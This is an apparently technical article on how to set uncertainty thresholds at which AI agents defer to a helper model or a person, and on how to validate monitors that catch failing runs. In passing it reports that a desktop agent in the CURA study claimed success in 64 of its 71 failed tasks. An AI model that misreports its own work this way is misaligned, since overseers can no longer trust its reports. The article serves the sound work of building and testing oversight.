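An uncertainty score ranks an agent's actions from least to most uncertain, but an engineer still has to choose the score at which the agent defers. She has four possible starting points, each requiring different data.

| Starting point | What the engineer needs | What the threshold controls |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | the loss from a mistake, the price of asking, and accurate risks for the agent and the helper | expected loss |
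| A budget of helper calls | scores from past runs, without labels | how often the agent defers |
| A tolerated error rate | past actions labelled right or wrong | errors among the actions the agent takes alone |
| A cap on needless interruptions | successful past runs | alarms on runs that would have succeeded |

Only the first approach, which includes Chow's rule, weighs the harm from mistakes against the harm from interruptions. Engineers often don't know how large these harms are, so they use one of the other approaches, and the resulting threshold can do more harm than good. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set a robot alarm to a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. Given the burden of stopping and resetting the robot, the alarm was worthwhile only if it interrupted at most 1.01% of successful runs with one robot policy and 0.45% with another. It actually interrupted 7.25% and 7.04%, respectively.

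### A budget of helper calls

Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, use a budget to decide when a small language model should defer to a larger one. The small model proposes each action. If its uncertainty is above the threshold, the large model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead. They set the threshold as follows:

1. The small model attempts 100 tasks alone, and a program records the uncertainty of every action.
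2. The engineer chooses K, the average number of large-model calls per run. In the experiments K was 5.
3. The program treats every recorded score as a possible threshold and counts how many actions exceed it.
4. It keeps the threshold that would have led to an average closest to K calls per run.

The 100 runs on ALFWorld's household tasks contained 2,411 actions, so to average five calls per run, the threshold has to be a value that about 500 of them (21%) exceed. Setting it this way needs no labels and no calls to the large model. But it doesn't limit mistakes, and an overconfident model gets as many calls as a well-calibrated one.

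Piatrashyn and colleagues did use labels to decide what to measure. GPT-5.2 judged 1,555 of the 2,411 steps correct, because they explored usefully or chose a suitable action, and 856 incorrect, for example because the agent was going in circles. These are the AUROCs for separating the two groups:

| Score | Computed on the action | Computed on the reasoning before it |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, average per token | 0.710 | 0.596 |
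| Likelihood, summed over tokens | 0.704 | 0.682 |
| Likelihood, average per token | 0.684 | 0.616 |

A model can word the same reasoning in many ways, so much of the uncertainty about its tokens is probably unrelated to the decision. An action is short, so its wording has less room to vary. A step that GPT-5.2 labels as purposeful can still be a mistake, and the labels don't show whether the larger model would have done better.

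The next table gives the results on 400 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one. The threshold applies to the average likelihood per token.

| Who chooses the actions | Tasks completed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | $9 |
| Small model, with calls to the large one at random | 77.0% | $14 |
| Small model, with calls when it is uncertain | 80.8% | $16 |
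| Large model alone | 78.3% | $45 |

The agent did as well as the large model alone, for roughly a third of the price, when the large model chose about 15% of the actions. But calling the large model at random accounts for 8.7 of the 12.5 percentage points gained. The other 3.8 could be due to chance for this pair of models, although Piatrashyn and colleagues report that calls based on uncertainty did better than random calls in every combination they tried. In MiniGrid, where the agent has to find a key and open a door, the same pair of models completed 95% of tasks, compared with 99% for GPT-5.2 alone.

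The average likelihood gave the best results overall, although it had the lowest AUROC of the three action scores. A later comparison by Li, Duan and colleagues also suggests that the benefit depends on the task. A ReDAct-style trigger that intervened during the run raised Qwen3.6-35B's success rate from 52.5% to 69.4% in ALFWorld, but lowered it from 65.5% to 64.3% in AppWorld.

### How deferring shifts the scores

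ReDAct's threshold comes from runs in which the small model acted alone. Once the large model takes some actions, the agent reaches states it didn't reach in those runs, and its later uncertainty scores follow a different distribution. For example, if the large model gets the agent out of a loop, the small model may be more confident for the rest of the run, and the agent may call the large model less often than planned. Piatrashyn and colleagues found the effect mild. They suggest a warm-up period with deferral switched on, during which a program adjusts the threshold until the agent makes the planned number of calls.

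A budget also doesn't control when the calls happen. In ALFWorld they came mostly late in the run, because the small model became more uncertain as it went further down a wrong path. Late calls use more tokens than randomly timed ones because the large model has to read a longer record, and they may leave too few steps to finish the task.

Farzaneh and Simeone's *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (2026) avoids the shift by testing every candidate threshold with deferral switched on. The agent runs a small model on a local device and defers to a larger one in the cloud. Each candidate must pass two statistical tests on complete runs, one showing that the success rate is above a chosen floor and the other that the share of deferred steps is below a chosen limit. If new tasks come from the same source as the test tasks, the selected threshold meets both conditions with at least 90%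 probability.

Testing every candidate on every calibration question takes many more runs than ReDAct's procedure. With 20 candidates and 187 HotpotQA calibration questions, it takes about 3,700 runs. Each candidate also includes a setting for how long the small model reasons, because long reasoning made the model more confident in poor actions and less likely to defer.

The success floors were modest, at 22% for HotpotQA and 52% for simulated household tasks. If no candidate passes, the system lets the small model act alone. This keeps cloud calls within the limit, but the success rate may fall below the floor. An agent that makes payments should instead defer every action.

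### Checking an error rate on held-out cases

Suppose an engineer wants at most 5% of the actions that an agent takes alone to be wrong. She fixes a threshold and collects labelled actions that played no part in choosing it. She then sets aside the ones the agent would have deferred and counts the errors among the rest. (A conformal cut-off such as KnowNo's instead limits failures over all tasks, including those where a person helped.)

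If the true error rate is r, the chance of finding no errors in n independent cases is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If the error rate on accepted cases is r = 0.05, the chance of finding no errors in n = 59 of them is (1 − r)^n, or 4.85%. A higher error rate would make that chance smaller. So if the engineer finds no errors in 59 accepted cases, she can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. With 58 cases the chance is 5.1%, which is slightly too high for 95% confidence.

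To conclude with 95% confidence that an agent's error rate on accepted actions is below 5%, a reviewer needs 59 cases if she finds no errors, 93 if she finds one, and 124 if she finds two. These numbers come from the Clopper–Pearson bound, the highest error rate at which so few errors would still occur at least 5% of the time. They count only accepted cases, so if the agent defers 40% of its actions, she has to label about 100 to get 59. The cases also have to be independent. Fifty-nine steps from one run don't qualify, because a single misunderstanding can affect all of them.

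### Correcting for many thresholds

An engineer who tries 20 thresholds on the same cases and keeps the best one can be misled by luck. If all 20 are slightly too loose and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64% if the tests are independent. She can correct for this in several ways:

- Divide the allowed 5% by the number of thresholds, known as the Bonferroni correction. Each of the 20 then has to pass at 0.25%, which takes 117 cases without an error instead of 59.
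- Test the thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first one that fails. This needs no division. The procedure can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes by luck, and the chance of that is at most 5%.
- Choose the threshold on one set of cases and test only that one on a fresh set. This again takes 59 cases, but she has to label both sets.

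Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, used the division with 200 calibration questions per dataset. Eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence. At a tolerated error rate of 20%, only 3 of the 22 model-dataset combinations had a threshold that passed. At 10%, none did, although the best model answered 91.8% of one dataset's test questions correctly. Two hundred questions are too few to confirm that an error rate near 8% is below 10%, because 16 errors in 200 give an upper bound of about 12% even before the correction.

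### Capping needless interruptions

Failures are often rare or hard to collect, but a working agent produces many successful runs. An engineer can use the successful runs to limit how often the agent interrupts a run that would have succeeded. Li, Duan and colleagues' harm budget is one such limit.

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, built such an alarm for an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent failed 71 of 361 tasks and claimed success in 64 of those failures, so its own reports were useless as a warning. Their monitor computes a risk score S for each step from signs such as long outputs, unusual screen changes and phrases like "not working". It then adds up the evidence:

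W(t) = max(0, W(t − 1) + S(t) − 0.5)

Each step adds its score minus 0.5 to a running total, so step scores of 1.0, 0.2 and 2.0 give totals of 0.5, 0.2 and 1.7. The effect of one odd step soon fades, but several in a row push the total over the threshold.

Kumar and colleagues tested thresholds in a fixed order on held-out successful runs, with false alarms capped at 10% of runs. The selected threshold interrupted 6.6% of successful runs and caught 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end. When an alarm brought in a stronger model to plan the task, the number of fully solved tasks rose from 290 to 305. The procedure guarantees a limit only on false alarms, not on missed failures.

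A monitor that never raises an alarm meets any cap on false alarms. In *PrefixGuard* (2026), which set a 10% cap, 25 of 48 trained monitors raised no alarm on any test run. By contrast, one version interrupted 8.8% of successful runs on τ²-bench and caught 83.7% of failures. An engineer can instead limit the share of failures that the monitor misses, but then she has no control over false alarms. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) found that a low rate of missed errors came with a high rate of false alarms.

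The cap on false alarms also has to apply to whole runs. If each step of a successful run has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 39% of 50-step runs will have at least one.

### From single steps to whole runs

Errors add up in the same way, so an agent that is 99% reliable per step has about a 61% chance of completing 50 independent steps without an error. To raise that chance to 90%, the error rate per step must be at most 0.21%. Confirming that rate by the method above takes about 1,420 error-free steps.

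Real steps aren't independent. With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of getting 50 steps right can be anywhere from 50%, if no run has more than one error, to 99%, if the errors always occur in the same runs. Lin and colleagues show how far the product of the step confidences can be from the run's actual success rate, using an agent that takes two steps that both depend on one toss of a fair coin. Each step succeeds half the time, so a stated confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for both, and the product is 0.25. But the run succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

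For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

If both probabilities are 0.9, this is 0.81 for independent steps and 0.855 for a correlation of 0.5.

Lin and colleagues compared the predicted and actual shares of error-free runs in ALFWorld with Qwen3.5-9B. They counted a step as correct if it didn't lengthen an expert planner's remaining plan. They predicted the share by multiplying the steps' success rates, which assumes that errors are independent. Over the first 20 steps, the prediction was 49% and the actual share was 62%. Over 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual share was 27%. The predictions were too low because errors were concentrated in certain runs.

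Multiplying an agent's stated confidences can also err in the other direction, overestimating the chance that a whole run succeeds. In chains of four maths problems, overconfidence about the individual answers inflated the product by 0.47, roughly ten times the effect of dependence. An engineer can avoid both problems by testing complete runs. If 29 independent runs all succeed, she can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. This test takes about as many steps as the 1,420 above but needs only 29 labels, and the steps within a run don't have to be independent.

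### Calibration at checkpoints

A system that defers partway through a run needs an estimate, at that point, of whether the run will succeed. Lin and colleagues propose measuring the calibration of such estimates with the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). At each checkpoint, for example after every step, the agent states the probability that the whole run will succeed. TC-ECE groups these probabilities into bins by value and compares each bin's average with the share of its checkpoints that come from successful runs. This requires only the final outcome of each run, so nobody has to label individual steps.

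Errors at different stages can cancel out. Suppose an agent states 0.7 at 100 early checkpoints, 85 of which belong to successful runs, and also at 100 late ones, 55 of which do. The success rate in that bin is 70%, so the measured error is zero, although the agent is too pessimistic early on and too optimistic later. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the average stated probability minus the success rate for different parts of the run:

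| Agent and task | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four agents were overconfident late in their runs, although the figure for Gemini is based on only 13 checkpoints. A fixed threshold on their stated confidence would often let an agent continue when it was about to fail. For Qwen2.5-32B, recalibrating on all checkpoints together reduced the calibration error (TC-ECE) from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

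In ALFWorld, the number of steps taken so far predicted success better than the agent's own forecast, with AUROCs of 0.755 and 0.533 respectively for Qwen3.5-9B. Llama's forecast had an AUROC of 0.293, which means it tended to assign a higher chance of success to runs that failed than to runs that succeeded. Recalibration brought Llama's TC-ECE below 0.001, but only by making the forecast nearly the same for every run.

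Waiting for late evidence is also risky. Qwen made its first error about a third of the way through a run, when its stated confidence in the action averaged 0.86. In 60% of these runs the agent later undid the damage, meaning the expert's remaining plan returned to its earlier length, but only 10% of them succeeded within the 50-step limit.

### Moving a threshold to new tasks

The guarantees above, like KnowNo's, hold only if the new cases resemble the calibration cases. A threshold set on easy tasks tends to let through too many errors on hard ones. Shen took thresholds meant to limit errors to 20% on school science questions and applied them to TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. All five models tested exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B still answered 96% of the questions and got half of those wrong. The models were less accurate on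 TruthfulQA, but their stated confidence hardly changed.

*SCOPE* (2026) found the same pattern for language models that judge which of two answers is better. With a target error rate of 10%, a threshold set on an easier benchmark gave error rates of up to 20% on harder ones. A threshold set on a harder benchmark gave error rates between 3.5% and 6.7% on easier ones, which means the models declined to judge many pairs they would have got right.

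Recalibrating a threshold on a few labelled examples from a new dataset can help. In *Pause and Reflect* (2026), two of the three models had several times the target error rate when a threshold set on easier reasoning questions was used on harder ones. Recalibrating on 25 labelled questions from the new dataset brought the errors back under control in every case, although the models answered fewer questions. But *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports that after a transfer between two sets of general-knowledge questions, the models answered nothing, however many examples from the new set the researchers added.

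These four studies tested single answers or judgements, not agents. In Römer and colleagues' 2025 work on robots, alarms exceeded their nominal false-alarm rates when the tests included unfamiliar objects and positions. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tries to correct this by updating a robot's alarm threshold after deployment. In simulation, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the updated threshold interrupted 8% to 9% of successful runs, while a fixed one interrupted 8% to 23%. But when several changes happened together and failures became common, the updated threshold interrupted 19% to 37% of successful runs.

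When the threshold was updated using every run, including failures, the monitor increasingly classified failures as normal and caught 29% of failing runs. Updating it using only successful runs raised this to 94%. The five runs available for calibration on the real robot were too few to set a 10% threshold.

### Testing the complete system

For the final test, an engineer should switch deferral on and run the agent only on tasks that she didn't use to choose the score or the threshold. She should keep all runs of the same task together, either in the tuning set or in the test set. Otherwise, the test partly measures how well the system handles tasks that were already used to tune it.

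If the agent does several kinds of work, each kind needs its own error rate. A combined error rate of 4% could mean 1% on lookups and 15% on refunds. Confirming a 5% limit separately for three kinds of task takes at least 177 accepted cases in total, even if none is wrong. Late steps should also be measured separately, because Lin and colleagues found the most overconfidence there.

The test must also count the helper's mistakes. If the agent takes 85% of the actions alone with an error rate of 5%, and the helper gets 10% of the rest wrong, the total error rate is 0.85 × 5% + 0.15 × 10% = 5.75%. The helper's error rate should be measured on deferred cases, because they may be harder than average. In ReDAct, the agent always accepted the large model's action, although GPT-5.2 failed more than a fifth of the ALFWorld tasks when it worked alone.

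Reporting both missed errors and needless deferrals shows when a monitor is meeting its target by flagging nothing or is sending nearly everything to the helper.

When the model changes, the deferral threshold needs a new test, even if the tasks stay the same, because the old error rate may no longer apply. Shen compared several ways of rescaling stated confidence. A single correction for all models and tasks left an average calibration error of 0.157, and a separate correction for each task left 0.155. Only a separate correction for each combination of model and task reduced the error substantially, to 0.072.
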